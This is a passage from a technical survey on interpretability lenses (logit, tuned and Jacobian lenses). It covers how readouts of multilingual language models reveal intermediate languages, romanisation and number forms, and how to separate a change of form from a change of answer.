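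Japanese and Chinese share many characters, so a readout that shows one character may not identify the language. Zhong and colleagues used 166 words that are written differently in the two languages, such as "principle", which is 原則 in Japanese and 原则 in Chinese. Because even these words can share a first character, they computed the probability of the whole word at each layer by multiplying the probability of each token given the tokens before it.

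Llama-2's middle layers used English before the model produced Japanese, as they do before it produces Chinese. Swallow's middle layers mixed English and Japanese. English was almost absent from LLM-jp's middle layers when the model copied Japanese words or completed Japanese descriptions.

The results were more informative when the output was French or Chinese, which neither Swallow nor LLM-jp was specifically trained on. LLM-jp gave Japanese a considerably higher probability than English before switching to Chinese, but gave English the higher probability before switching to French. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a model uses whichever of its main languages is closer to the target. Swallow doesn't quite fit this rule. In translations between French and Chinese, its middle layers gave Japanese a higher probability when the target was French. Zhong and colleagues suspect that French–Chinese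 word pairs in the training data may be responsible, but say that this is hard to verify.

They also report cases where the content of the answer changes along with its language. For questions whose answer depends on the country, such as the month the school year starts in Japan, the middle layers first gave an answer that fit the culture of the intermediate language, and later layers corrected it.

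### Many languages and shared characters

Schut and colleagues' study included the 35-billion-parameter version of Aya-23. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, examined the 8-billion-parameter version and tracked 13 languages at once across 54 translation tasks. They describe its training data as balanced, though the corpus isn't public. When Aya translated from English to Chinese, tokens from several languages had appreciable probabilities in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither source nor target. English was still the most probable. Llama 3.1-8B followed the familiar pattern, with English leading until the final layers and few other languages visible.

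Trinley and colleagues attribute the Japanese tokens to relationships between languages. Shared characters are a simpler possible explanation. Their word list is meant to keep overlap between languages low, but one of the words in their sample prompt is "heart", which is 心脏 in Chinese and 心臓 in Japanese. If a readout gives 心 a high probability, that probability could count towards either language.

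They also compared the total area under each language's probability curve. Having a language as the output made a significant difference for 12 of the 13 languages, while having it as the input did so for only seven. That agrees with the behaviour of LLM-jp and with the missing French word in the Llama-2 experiments. But the comparison favours the output language, because the area includes the last layers, where that language must be the most probable for the translation to succeed.

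The third model, Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, is Llama-2 with additional training on Chinese. When it translated from English to Chinese, Chinese led through most of its layers. Since Chinese was also the output language, this shows only that the model didn't detour through another language. It doesn't establish that Chinese would lead when the output is in some other language, as it does in Baichuan-2.

The problem of shared characters was harder to avoid in a study of models that reason at length before answering. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) trained a model called CAT-Thinking to write its reasoning in Japanese, even for questions in English. CAT-Thinking is derived from Qwen-3-Swallow-8B, a version of Qwen-3-8B with extra Japanese training. Jinnai applied the logit lens to all three models at the position of the first reasoning token, using 50 questions from each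 of three benchmarks and 30 from a fourth. Because many tokens could be either Japanese or Chinese, he reports results only for English versus non-English.

Qwen-3 shifted towards English at an earlier layer than Qwen-3-Swallow and CAT-Thinking. Those two had similar curves until the last few layers, where Qwen-3-Swallow turned to English and CAT-Thinking to non-English tokens. When Jinnai looked through the tokens by hand, those from CAT-Thinking seemed mostly Japanese from early on, while those from Qwen-3 and Qwen-3-Swallow included a lot of Chinese. Tamo and colleagues had found English in the middle layers of the larger Qwen-3, but none of their prompts were in Chinese.

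The position Jinnai chose limits what one can conclude about reasoning. CAT-Thinking opened 85% of its reasoning traces, and almost all of those on science and competition mathematics questions, with a sentence asking whether it was allowed to solve the problem. The readout therefore mostly covers the start of a stock phrase. At that point the model has no answer to express in two forms, so the categories of handover, overlap and return don't apply.

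The leading tokens in the middle layers are thus in English for models whose main language is English, and in the model's own main language or languages for the others. The table below lists the results by model. Studies marked "by language" did not check whether the leading tokens were translations of the final one.

| Model | Language in the middle layers | Pattern | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Mistral-7B | English | Handover; overlap when Llama-2 copies Chinese | Wendler and colleagues |
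| Llama-3-8B | English | Handover | Wu and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-27B, Mixtral-8x22B, Llama-3.1-70B, Aya-23-35B | English, for 41 to 71% of Mandarin words | Detour of unknown type | Schut and colleagues |
| Qwen-3-32B | English | Handover, by language | Tamo and colleagues |
| Baichuan-2 | Chinese | Handover, by language | Wu and colleagues |
| Swallow-13B | English and Japanese | Handover to French and Chinese; a mixture for Japanese | Zhong and colleagues |
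| LLM-jp-13B | English or Japanese, depending on the output | Handover to French and Chinese; no detour for Japanese-only tasks | Zhong and colleagues |
| Aya-23-8B | Several, with English strongest | Handover | Trinley and colleagues |
| BLOOM-7.1B | None | None | Wu and colleagues |

If balanced training were enough to remove the pivot, Aya-23 should look like BLOOM, but both Aya models still favour English. None of these studies reports a return.

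### Latin letters before the native script

A word can also have more than one surface form within the same language. The Hindi word for "door" is दरवाज़ा, which people also write in Latin letters as "darwaza". This use of Latin letters is called romanisation, and unlike translation, it changes only the word's spelling.

In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-2-7B to translate the French "porte" into Hindi. In layers 20 to 29 of 32, fragments of the romanised word, such as "aza" and "j", appeared intermittently in the readout before it settled on the Hindi characters. Saji and colleagues call this latent romanisation.

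To measure how common it is, they defined a latent fraction for each layer l:

LF(l) = (1/N) Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_t r(l, t, i)

Here N is the number of words in the test and T_i is the number of tokens the model needs to write word i. The term r(l, t, i) is 1 if any romanised piece of the word has a probability above 0.1 at layer l while the model generates token t, and 0 otherwise. A four-token word for which r is 1 at layer 30 during only one token contributes 0.25 for that layer. For the first token, a piece counts if it is the whole romanised word or its beginning, and for the last token, if it is the whole word or its ending. For the tokens in between, any substring counts, so more pieces qualify than for the first or last token.

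The main measurements come from the last ten layers of an instruction-tuned, 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model translating from English into seven languages. The latent fraction ranged from 0 to 0.01 in most languages during the first token of a word, and from 0 to 0.2 during the last token. At the layers where the fraction was highest, a romanised piece therefore appeared in about one word in five. The fraction tended to rise towards the end of the network and peak just before the final layers.

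To compare tasks, Saji and colleagues looked only at the last token of each word and counted a hit if a romanised piece passed the threshold in any of the ten layers. Hits were more frequent for repetition than for translation or cloze. They suggest that because copying is easy, the word is determined in an earlier layer, which leaves more layers before it appears in its native script.

Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian all showed the effect, and individual examples in Greek, Ukrainian, Arabic, Amharic and Hebrew looked similar. Chinese did not show it, and the proposed explanations are its logographic script and its larger share of training data. The number of tokens may also matter, because romanisation is most frequent when the model generates the later tokens of a word, and many Chinese words have only one token.

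Saji and colleagues describe romanisation as a bridge between English-centred middle layers and the native script. In the figures, however, the two forms seem to belong to different steps, with English appearing when the model chooses the word and Latin letters when it completes it. The English word leads in the middle layers during the first token, when romanised pieces almost never appear. By the last token, the model has already written most of the word in its native script and only has to finish the spelling. A Latin-letter ending is useful for that, but an English translation isn't. The figures therefore give little support to the idea that "door" turns into "darwaza" and then into दरवाज़ा within a single pass through the layers.

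An English translation and a romanised spelling can also be hard to tell apart when the answer is an English loanword. A sample cloze prompt in the same study has the answer बॉल, the English word "ball" in Hindi characters. If "ball" appears in the readout, it could be either one.

When prompts asked Gemma-2 to translate French words into romanised Malayalam or Tamil, the target word became readable one or two layers earlier than when they asked for the native script, where it emerged only from layer 40 of 42. English still led in the middle layers in both cases. The romanised form is the final output here rather than an intermediate step, but the result fits the order seen elsewhere, with Latin letters readable slightly before native ones.

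### Transliteration

Transliteration only requires the model to rewrite a given word in another script, whereas the earlier tasks also required it to find the right word. In an example from *The Latin Substrate*, Llama-2-13B had to write the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Neither script uses Latin letters, but from layer 20 of 40 onwards the readout contained "ka", "adu" and "va", pieces of the romanised form "kaduva". When the same model converted the Hindi word for "rain", "barish", into Cyrillic, the pieces "bar" and "ari" appeared first.

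The authors measured the latent fraction for about 130 Malayalam words in five target scripts, and repeated the test with Greek words. They used three Llama models and two from the Aya-Expanse family, a successor to Aya-23. Romanised pieces appeared in the upper layers for all the target scripts, and the latent fraction was consistently higher than in Saji and colleagues' translation, repetition and cloze tasks. The task may well explain the higher fraction, since transliteration depends on how a word sounds and Latin letters are a convenient way to record sound. But the earlier measurements came mainly from Gemma-2, so the difference between models could explain some of the increase.

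The individual examples in both studies show a shift from Latin letters to the native script. The latent fraction can't confirm that this is the usual pattern, because a romanised token with a probability of 0.12 passes the threshold even if the native-script token has 0.6 at the same layer. The main text of *The Latin Substrate* describes the measure as requiring the romanised piece to be the top prediction, but the formula in the appendix contains only the threshold.

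The fragments in the "porte" example appear intermittently before the native script takes over, so they don't show a return. Neither study reports how often the native form led in the layers before a romanised piece appeared. Such a sequence would also be hard to see in the Llama-3 models, because their tokenizer breaks Devanagari characters into fragments that are unreadable on their own.

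## Why a readout shows one form rather than another

Several factors contribute to a token's score in a readout. The token "8" can score well because the hidden state encodes the number eight or because it raises the scores of all digits, and the lens may also be biased towards some tokens. The highest-scoring form can therefore change from layer to layer while the answer stays the same.

### An additive example

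Suppose that a token's logit is the sum of a value part, which depends only on the number the token names, and a form part, which depends only on how the token writes it:

logit(value, form) = a(value) + b(form)

The table applies this rule to invented numbers for a model with four layers. The values are 8 and 7, and each can be written as a digit, an English word or a Chinese character. The value part for 7 is always 0.

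| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value part for 8 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Form parts (digit, word, character) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 1.5, 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 4, 0, 0 |
| Logit of "8" | 3 | 4.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Logit of "eight" | 2 | 5.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Logit of 八 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Logit of "7" | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Logit of "seven" | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Logit of 七 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Top token | "8" | "eight" | 八 | "8" |

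The top token changes from "8" to "eight" to 八 and back to "8", so this is a return. The value part for 8 grows at every layer, and the logit of "8" never falls. "8" stops being the top token only because the logits of "eight" and then 八 rise faster.

The value part has no influence on which form leads, because it cancels in the difference between two forms of the same number:

logit("8") − logit("eight") = b(digit) − b(word)

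At layer 2 this difference is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, and it would still be −1 if the value part were 400. When two numbers are in the same form, the form part cancels instead, so "8" leads "7" by 2, 4, 5 and 6 over the four layers, and "eight" leads "seven" by the same amounts.

If logits worked like this, every number would change form at the same layers. In the table, "seven" outscores "7" at layer 2 and 七 outscores both at layer 3, and the forms of eight follow the same pattern. The gap between word and digit at a given layer would be the same whether the answer was 3 or 8. A detour would then reflect the layer and the kind of prompt, and we could learn nothing from it about how the model works out a particular sum.

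A token's logit is the dot product of the state with the token's unembedding row. If the row for "8" were the sum of a direction for eight and a direction for digits, then a(8) and b(digit) would be the state's dot products with those directions. Anything in the state that pointed along the direction for English words would raise the logit for "eight", including traces of an English sentence earlier in the prompt.

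### Features shared between tokens

Real unembedding rows don't come with a labelled value direction and form direction. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, learned the parts from the rows themselves. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The row for token v becomes

w_v = μ + Σ_i z_(v,i) d_i + r_v

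where μ is the average row, d_i is a dictionary entry, or feature, z_(v,i) is how strongly the token uses it, and r_v is whatever the dictionary fails to capture. In the main version for Qwen3.5-2B, each row uses at most 256 of 65,536 features. The dot product of this sum with the vector that a lens passes to the unembedding splits the token's logit in the same way, so every feature has a signed contribution. In the difference between two tokens' logits, μ cancels.

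For example, after "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the model scores "bug" 20.37 logits above "insect". The features contribute 20.43 to this gap and the remainder contributes −0.06. Features related to software defects contribute the most.

Some features behave like value parts. One covers words for "mosquito" in English, Chinese and Vietnamese, and another covers "defect" and its Chinese and Russian equivalents. Others capture only form, such as single capital letters after a space. Many tokens combine the two kinds. Qwen's token "-based" combines a group of features for hyphenated endings with another for the phrase "based on". In Ministral-3-8B, an open model from Mistral, "Paris" combines groups for France, for major cities and for the spelling "par".

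The method can also trace a change of form across layers. When Ministral processes the sentence "We propose a new simple network architecture", its readout at one position contains "einf", the beginning of the German word for "simple". At a later layer, the readout at that position contains "straightforward". Features for simplicity support both tokens.

The additive example wrongly assumes that every form of a value gets the same value part. In Ministral, features for numbers also contribute to the names of weekdays and months, but by very different amounts. The feature for seven is the strongest contributor to "July", while the feature for five ranks 68th for "May", and "October" has no feature for ten. If the forms of a number differed in the same way, growing support for the value could by itself change which form leads. Suppose the row for "eight" multiplies the value part by 1.3 and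 the row for "8" multiplies it by 1, with form parts fixed at 0 and 1 respectively. The digit leads by 3 to 2.6 when the value part is 2, but the word leads by 6.5 to 6 when the value part is 5. In the counting tasks on Qwen3-8B, the digits had hardly any value part.

The steps around the unembedding also change the gaps between logits. The final normalisation divides by the size of the whole vector, so unrelated content in the state can shrink all the gaps. Google's Gemma-4 models also pass each logit x through 30·tanh(x/30). This keeps the tokens in the same order but compresses the gaps at high scores, so the value part no longer cancels exactly.

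He and colleagues tested their reconstruction on 8,009 logit differences from six models. It identified the higher-scoring token in 92.6% of cases, with a median relative error of about 10%. It works worst for near ties because the average error was between 0.64 and 0.71 logits whatever the size of the true gap. Only 23% of the smallest gaps met their standard (the right sign and an error below half the gap), compared with 97% of the largest. An overlap between "8" and "eight" is a near tie by definition, so the method would be poorly suited to explaining it.

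The features also overlap to some extent. When the researchers removed one feature's direction from a decoded state in the Qwen3.5 models, the score typically fell by 1.3 to 1.7 times that feature's listed contribution. In the two models they checked, most of the excess came from other features that point partly the same way. A dictionary trained from a different random start can also divide the same score differently. Splitting a score into value and form is therefore useful, but the split is not unique.

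### Constant preferences in the logit lens

Part of a readout's preference for one form can be the same on every prompt. To look for such constant preferences, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, both for the readouts at a given layer and for the model's real outputs. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two sets of averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence at most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits. Missing information alone need not produce a gap, since a readout that lacked information could still predict each token about as often as it occurs.

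If the logit lens favoured "eight" over "8" everywhere, it would produce a detour even in a model that didn't use English number words. The 4 to 5 bit figure covers the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't show that number words are among the favoured tokens. One control is to measure the gap between "eight" and "8" on prompts unrelated to numbers and subtract it from the gap on arithmetic prompts.

In some models, the logit lens hardly works. Its readouts for GPT-Neo-2.7B were uninterpretable before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the token the model had just read. A digit that appears in the early layers of these two models may therefore just be copied from the input, as in GPT-NeoX.

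If the logit lens can't read BLOOM's middle layers, Wu and colleagues' failure to find a clear language there is weak evidence that the model has no middle language.

### How the tuned lens can hide a detour

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to fix these problems. It transforms the hidden state before applying the logit lens:

TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

Each layer has its own matrix A_l and constant vector b_l. The constant represents what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix corrects for gradual changes in how hidden states encode information. For instance, in Pythia-12B, two coordinates with extreme values first appear at layer 4 and dominate the variation in the hidden states from there on.

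Training the tuned lens left the model unchanged and adjusted A_l and b_l to minimise the divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final distribution. It took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the model's output better.

The same objective can erase a detour, because it trains the lens to predict the form the model finally writes and penalizes it for showing a different form in the middle layers. In the invented example, adding 3 to the digit's form part at layers 2 and 3 would be enough. "8" would then beat "eight" by 7.5 to 5.5 at layer 2 and 八 by 8 to 7 at layer 3, and the return would disappear. The constant b_l could do this alone if the training text usually called for digits. Where the required form varies, A_l could use another cue in the hidden state, such as a direction that marks a Chinese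 context, to raise the scores of Chinese tokens.

A comparison in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that this happens in practice. The Anthropic paper applied three lenses to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of "small". Under the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, the top token went from "opposite" to "big" or "large" and then to the Chinese answer. The tuned lens gave the Chinese answer from early on, with "big" only at lower ranks. When the model had to identify Mars and then give its colour, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model, while the other two showed "Mars" first.

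In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens and the logit lens gave almost identical distributions once the tuned lens's bias term, b_l, was removed. Since b_l is the same for every prompt, whatever form it favours in those layers is weak evidence about the prompt. The bias may also explain some of the very common words that Gupta and colleagues found in the early layers with a tuned lens, because common words are the best prediction when a lens has little usable input.

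Belrose and colleagues showed that the tuned lens depends on information the model also uses. They found the directions in the hidden state whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions inside the model. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the sizes of the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the lens does more than exploit accidental correlations. However, removing a direction that encodes the value eight would disturb both the lens and the model whichever form each favoured, so the test can't rule out that the model passes through another form that the lens doesn't show.

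### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens also applies a matrix to the hidden state, but researchers compute that matrix from the model's own derivatives instead of training it to match the output. For each layer l, the matrix is

J_l = E[∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(l,t)]

The derivative records how much the final hidden state at position t′ changes when the state at layer l and position t changes slightly. E denotes an average over positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards and over 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each. The readout is then

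softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the readout is the logit lens. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers used the next-to-last layer instead of the last one because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

The tuned lens learns which outputs tend to accompany a hidden state. The Jacobian lens estimates which outputs a change in the hidden state would promote, averaged over 1,000 ordinary texts. On a Chinese prompt, the later layers may convert a direction for "big" into 大, but few of the averaged texts contain contexts like that. The Jacobian lens can therefore show "big" where the tuned lens would show 大. For the same reason, it may favour whichever form is most common in the sampled texts.

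The readout also favours words the model could say later. In a sample of 128 tokens, only about one in 65 pairs of positions match a position with itself, although the effect on the same position is probably larger than on any single later one. When Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, "halfway" and "done" ranked high in the readout, though neither was in the prompt or the answer. "Eight" could rank high in the same way, because a model with the number eight in its hidden state might well use the word in a later sentence even if the next token has to be a digit.

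*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes two variants that could separate these cases. One counts only the effect on the same position, with attention between positions switched off, and the other counts only effects on later positions. The main results changed little between variants, but the comparison measured how well each found unspoken intermediate concepts, not which form of a concept ranked first. If "eight" ranked first only in the second variant, it would probably be a word for later use rather than a stage on the way to "8".

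In roughly the last 8% of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the readout switches to the token the model is about to write. The lens's accuracy at predicting the next token is near zero in most of the early layers, rises slowly through the middle and jumps at the end. The readout should therefore switch to the digit late on any prompt whose answer is a digit, whatever the earlier layers showed. The switch from English to Chinese in the largest Llama-2 occurs at a similar depth, about 89% of the way through.

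### Numbers and languages in the Jacobian lens

The examples with numbers contain both digits and words. In one, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout moved from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", and then to the rest of "crookedly". The instruction used digits, but the intermediate result and the answer appeared as English words. The move from "nine" to "seven" follows the calculation, so it is a change of value.

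In another example, the model silently counted the characters in a 40-character line of text. The readout contained round numbers as words ("forty", "fifty" and "thirty") and other numbers as digits (39, 41 and 43). The lens can only display single tokens, and "forty-one" presumably takes several, so the tokenizer may well have determined the form.

The same restriction could explain why the readout showed digits rather than number words when Claude Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) * 2 + 7. The intermediate results 21 and 42 reached the top of the readout in that order, followed by the answer 49. The English names of these numbers are also too long for a single token in most vocabularies, so their absence doesn't show that the model handled this calculation differently from 3² − 2.

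The researchers built an extension for longer words, called the template lens. It takes the average hidden state just before a given word and subtracts the average for other words. It recovered "blackmail" where the Jacobian lens showed only "black", so it could in principle compare "forty-one" with 41. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer in early layers, without intermediate steps.

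For the Chinese antonym, the Jacobian lens displayed "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" alongside 大. This seems to fit the additive picture, with some tokens for the value and another for the language in which to express it. Chinese can also appear when nothing in the task calls for it. When Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results in English, the readout contained "fake", "fraud" and the Chinese character for "fake".

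### The effect of the fitting text

The form that a Jacobian lens ranks first can depend on the texts used to compute the lens. He et al. computed one lens from 100 English web texts and another from 100 Chinese ones, then applied both to the same hidden states from 80 prompts. One prompt asked in Chinese for the capital of the UK. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese name, 伦敦.

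Across the four layers tested, the two lenses gave different top tokens on 51 to 80% of prompts in Qwen3.5-9B and on 64 to 100% in Ministral-3-8B. The choice of texts can't explain this, since two Ministral lenses computed from different texts in the same language disagreed on only 1 to 10% of prompts. Differences between scripts don't fully explain it either, because lenses fitted on English and German also disagreed often. Trained lenses can disagree too, as English and Chinese versions of a lens related to the tuned lens did on 94% of prompts at layer 24 of Qwen3.5-9B, though on only 24% at layer 29.

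A different top token may be another form of the same answer or a different answer. He and colleagues used their features to check which. Where the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens, the same feature contributed most to both in 44% of cases in Qwen and about 60% in Ministral. This suggests that many of these differences are only in form. But a shared feature may be as broad as "major cities", which would support both "Paris" and "London", so the percentages don't give the exact share of translations.

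These results weaken one argument that the model "thinks in English", since an English word in a Jacobian lens readout may come from English sample texts. They don't explain away the antonym example, because the logit lens, which uses no sample texts, also gave "big" or "large" before the Chinese answer. Wendler and colleagues' evidence for English in Llama-2 also comes from the logit lens, so any distortion there must have another source, such as a constant bias toward certain tokens, as in GPT-Neo.

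For arithmetic problems whose expected answer was a digit in both languages, the English and Chinese lenses did not split by script. A more direct test of "8" versus "eight" would compute one lens from texts that spell numbers out and another from tables or code.

### Comparing the lenses

All three lenses use the same unembedding matrix, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If the row for "eight" responds to something unrelated to the number, every lens can have the same error.

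The meaning of a disagreement between lenses also depends on the depth. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, any two of the lenses almost never agree on the top token, so a disagreement there may only reflect noise. In the last few layers, all three converge on the model's output, so agreement is trivial. A comparison is most useful between about 60% and 90% of the way through, where the logit lens and the Jacobian lens increasingly agree with each other while the tuned lens differs from both.

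If the logit lens and the Jacobian lens both give "eight" at such a layer but the tuned lens gives "8", the most likely explanation is that the hidden state favours the word and the tuned lens has learned to convert it to the digit. If only the logit lens gives "eight", a mismatch of coordinates or a constant preference is more plausible. If only the Jacobian lens gives "eight", the model may use the word at a later position, or the sample texts may have biased the lens towards it. Restricting the lens to the same position would test the first possibility, and computing it from other texts would test the second.

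A detour in the tuned lens would be harder to dismiss, because the lens is trained to match the model's final output. If the hidden state at that layer had contained a clear linear cue that the answer should be a digit, the lens could have learned to use it. Seeing "Eight" ranked first would therefore suggest that the model had not yet selected a form. This inference is weaker for unusual prompts, since the lens is trained on ordinary text, where few next tokens are answers to sums.

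Lenses can also give the same value in different forms, as they did with "London" and 伦敦. Both readouts support the claim that layer 26 encodes the capital of the UK, but neither is good evidence that it does so in English or in Chinese.

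## Measuring detours and separating a change of form from a change of answer

Suppose that "8" is the top token at one layer, "eight" at the next and "8" again at the final layer. To find out whether the answer changed, we have to score all the forms of eight together as well as each token separately. The calculation is short, but its result depends heavily on which tokens we count as forms of each value.

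### Scoring values as well as tokens

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the candidate values, including at least one wrong one, and list the surface forms of each.
2. Decode every layer at the position where the model produces its answer.
3. Add up the probabilities of each value's forms to get its pooled probability.
4. Divide each form's probability by the pooled probability to get its share.
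5. Record the top token and the top value at every layer. For both, count how often the leader changes and note the settling depth, the first layer after which the leader stays the same.

If S(v) is the list of forms for value v, and P_l(s) is the probability of token s at layer l, then

P_l(v) = Σ_(s in S(v)) P_l(s)

share_l(s) = P_l(s) / P_l(v)

A token's probability is therefore the pooled probability of its value multiplied by the token's share of that pool. If the pooled probability drops, the readout has shifted towards another value or towards tokens outside the lists. If only the share drops, other forms of the same value have gained probability.

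The table below applies this to the invented four-layer example, in which the three forms of 8 and the three forms of 7 make up the whole vocabulary.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "8" | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| Probability of "eight" | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Probability of 八 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Pooled probability of the value 8 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.998 |
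| Share of "8" within the value 8 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.96 |

Between layers 1 and 3, the probability of "8" falls to 18% of its starting level. The whole decline comes from the change of form, because the pooled probability grows by a factor of 1.13 while the share held by "8" falls to 16% of its starting level. The top token changes three times and settles at layer 4, whereas the top value settles at layer 1 because it never changes.

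The two quantities separate perfectly here because each logit in the example is the sum of a value part and a form part. When we add up the forms, the form parts cancel, and the pooled probability of 8 is

P(8) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

where a is the value part for 8 and the value part for 7 is zero. The shares depend only on the form parts. In a real model, one form's unembedding row can respond more strongly to the value than another's, so the separation is approximate.

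In a second example, digits are the only available form, and the value part for 8 is 2, −1, 3 and 6 at layers 1 to 4. The probability of "8" is then 0.88, 0.27, 0.95 and 0.998. At layer 2 the token "7" leads with probability 0.73, so the answer itself changes. It changes back at layer 3, where the top token and the top value both settle after changing twice. The probability of "8" dips and recovers in both examples, but the top token changes more often in the first, where the answer stays the same.

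A measure based on tokens alone cannot separate a change of form from a change of answer. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) found that when GPT-2 answered questions about a set of documents, the gap between its first correct prediction and the layer where that prediction became final was largest on average when the relevant document was in the middle of the input. A large gap could mean that the model switched between answers, or that it switched between ways of writing one answer, as in the first invented example, where the gap is three layers by token and zero by value.

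Real vocabularies contain far more than the listed tokens, so the total probability of the candidate values is also worth recording. If that total is tiny, their ranking means little. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) computed such a total in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*. They gave open models with up to 14 billion parameters short stories about family relations, ending in phrases such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and added up the probabilities of 14 words, including "daughter", "uncle" and "niece". In every model, these words together had most of the probability by around two-thirds of the way through the layers. In earlier layers the total was low, so a lead for "daughter" over "niece" there would be weak evidence of anything.

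### Which tokens to count

Leading spaces can easily cause errors. Llama-3's tokenizer can attach a space to the front of a word but not to a number, so "eight" and " eight" are separate tokens, while "8" has only one version. Capitalisation adds more versions of the word. Most words in running text follow a space, and a middle layer may well favour " eight" even after a prompt such as "13=5+", where no space belongs. A list of answer tokens that contained only "eight" would then miss most of the detour. After "The answer is", Llama-3 has to produce a separate space before "8", so a low score for "8" is normal at that position, and the place to look for the digit is one token later.

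The first token of a longer number can be ambiguous, since "one" can stand for 1 or begin "one hundred and twelve". If we count it towards 1 while the model is computing 112, we record a change of answer that never happened. The simplest remedy is to use only prompts whose plausible answers are small and have single-token names. Another is to multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in the word, as Zhong and colleagues did for Japanese. But to decode the second token, we have to add the first to the input, which makes the rest of the word easier to predict than it was when the model produced the first token.

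Digits have the same ambiguity in models that split numbers. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked models to count ten repetitions of a word. The Llama-3.2 models have a token for 10, but Qwen2.5 writes it as "1" followed by "0". The paper reports that the correct answer emerges and stabilises in the two larger Qwen models, but notes in its limitations section that the readout can't track "10" in Qwen2.5. A top-ranked "1" would fit an answer of 10, but also 1, 12 or 14.

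When the token lists differ in length, pooling favours the value with the longer list. Suppose the list for 8 has five tokens, each with a logit of 0, and the list for 7 has one token with a logit of 1. The pooled probability of 8, counting only these six tokens, is 5 / (5 + e) = 0.65, although the token with the highest logit is "7". The lists should therefore match form by form, pairing "seven" with "eight" and 七 with 八. Ordinary words are hard to match this way. Trinley and colleagues summed over synonyms in 13 languages, and a language with more synonyms for a word would tend to get a higher curve.

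One can also score each value by its most probable form alone. *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) does this when ranking possible answers to factual questions by the model's output. This rule removes the advantage of having many listed forms, but it understates a value whose probability is spread across several of them. If "8", "eight" and 八 each have a probability of 0.2 and "7" has 0.3, the rule ranks 7 first, although the forms of 8 total 0.6. When the two rules disagree about the top value at a layer, it is safer to treat that value as undecided.

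Many studies ignore probabilities below a threshold, often 0.1. In the invented example, this threshold would exclude "8" at layer 3, where it has a probability of 0.09, even though all forms of that value together have a probability of 0.99. Applying the threshold before summing the forms can also exclude a value entirely. Three forms at 0.09 each add up to 0.27, but all three would be dropped before they could be added.

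Whether a token passes a probability threshold also depends on the overall scale of the logits. If we halve every logit at layer 3, the probability of "8" rises to 0.17, which is above the threshold. Trinley and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches, and applied the unembedding to the residual stream without the final normalisation. That step sets the scale of the logits, so the same threshold may admit different tokens in a study that normalises. However, multiplying all the logits in a single readout by the same positive number doesn't change the order of the forms.

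A list for a wrong value shows whether a detour has anything to do with the answer. If "eight" overtakes "8" at some layer, we can check whether "seven" overtakes "7" there too. The relevant quantity is a difference between two differences:

[log P("eight") − log P("8")] − [log P("seven") − log P("7")]

In the invented example this is zero at every layer, because the preference for a notation doesn't depend on the number. A clearly positive value would mean the word form is tied specifically to eight. The baseline number should not appear in the prompt or be the model's most likely mistake. Some models copy input numbers into the readout, which is the reason for the first requirement. Using several wrong values reduces the risk of an unlucky choice.

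### What a restricted readout leaves out

Researchers often score only the tokens that count as valid answers, such as the digits or the letters A to D. In the invented example, a readout restricted to "8" and "7" gives 8 a probability of 0.88, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.998, the same as the pooled probability. This restricted readout gives the correct value but doesn't show the detour at all.

That agreement depends on the value part being equally strong in every form. In Garcia's counting tasks, where the digit rows hardly responded to the count, a digits-only readout would miss a number that another form might show.

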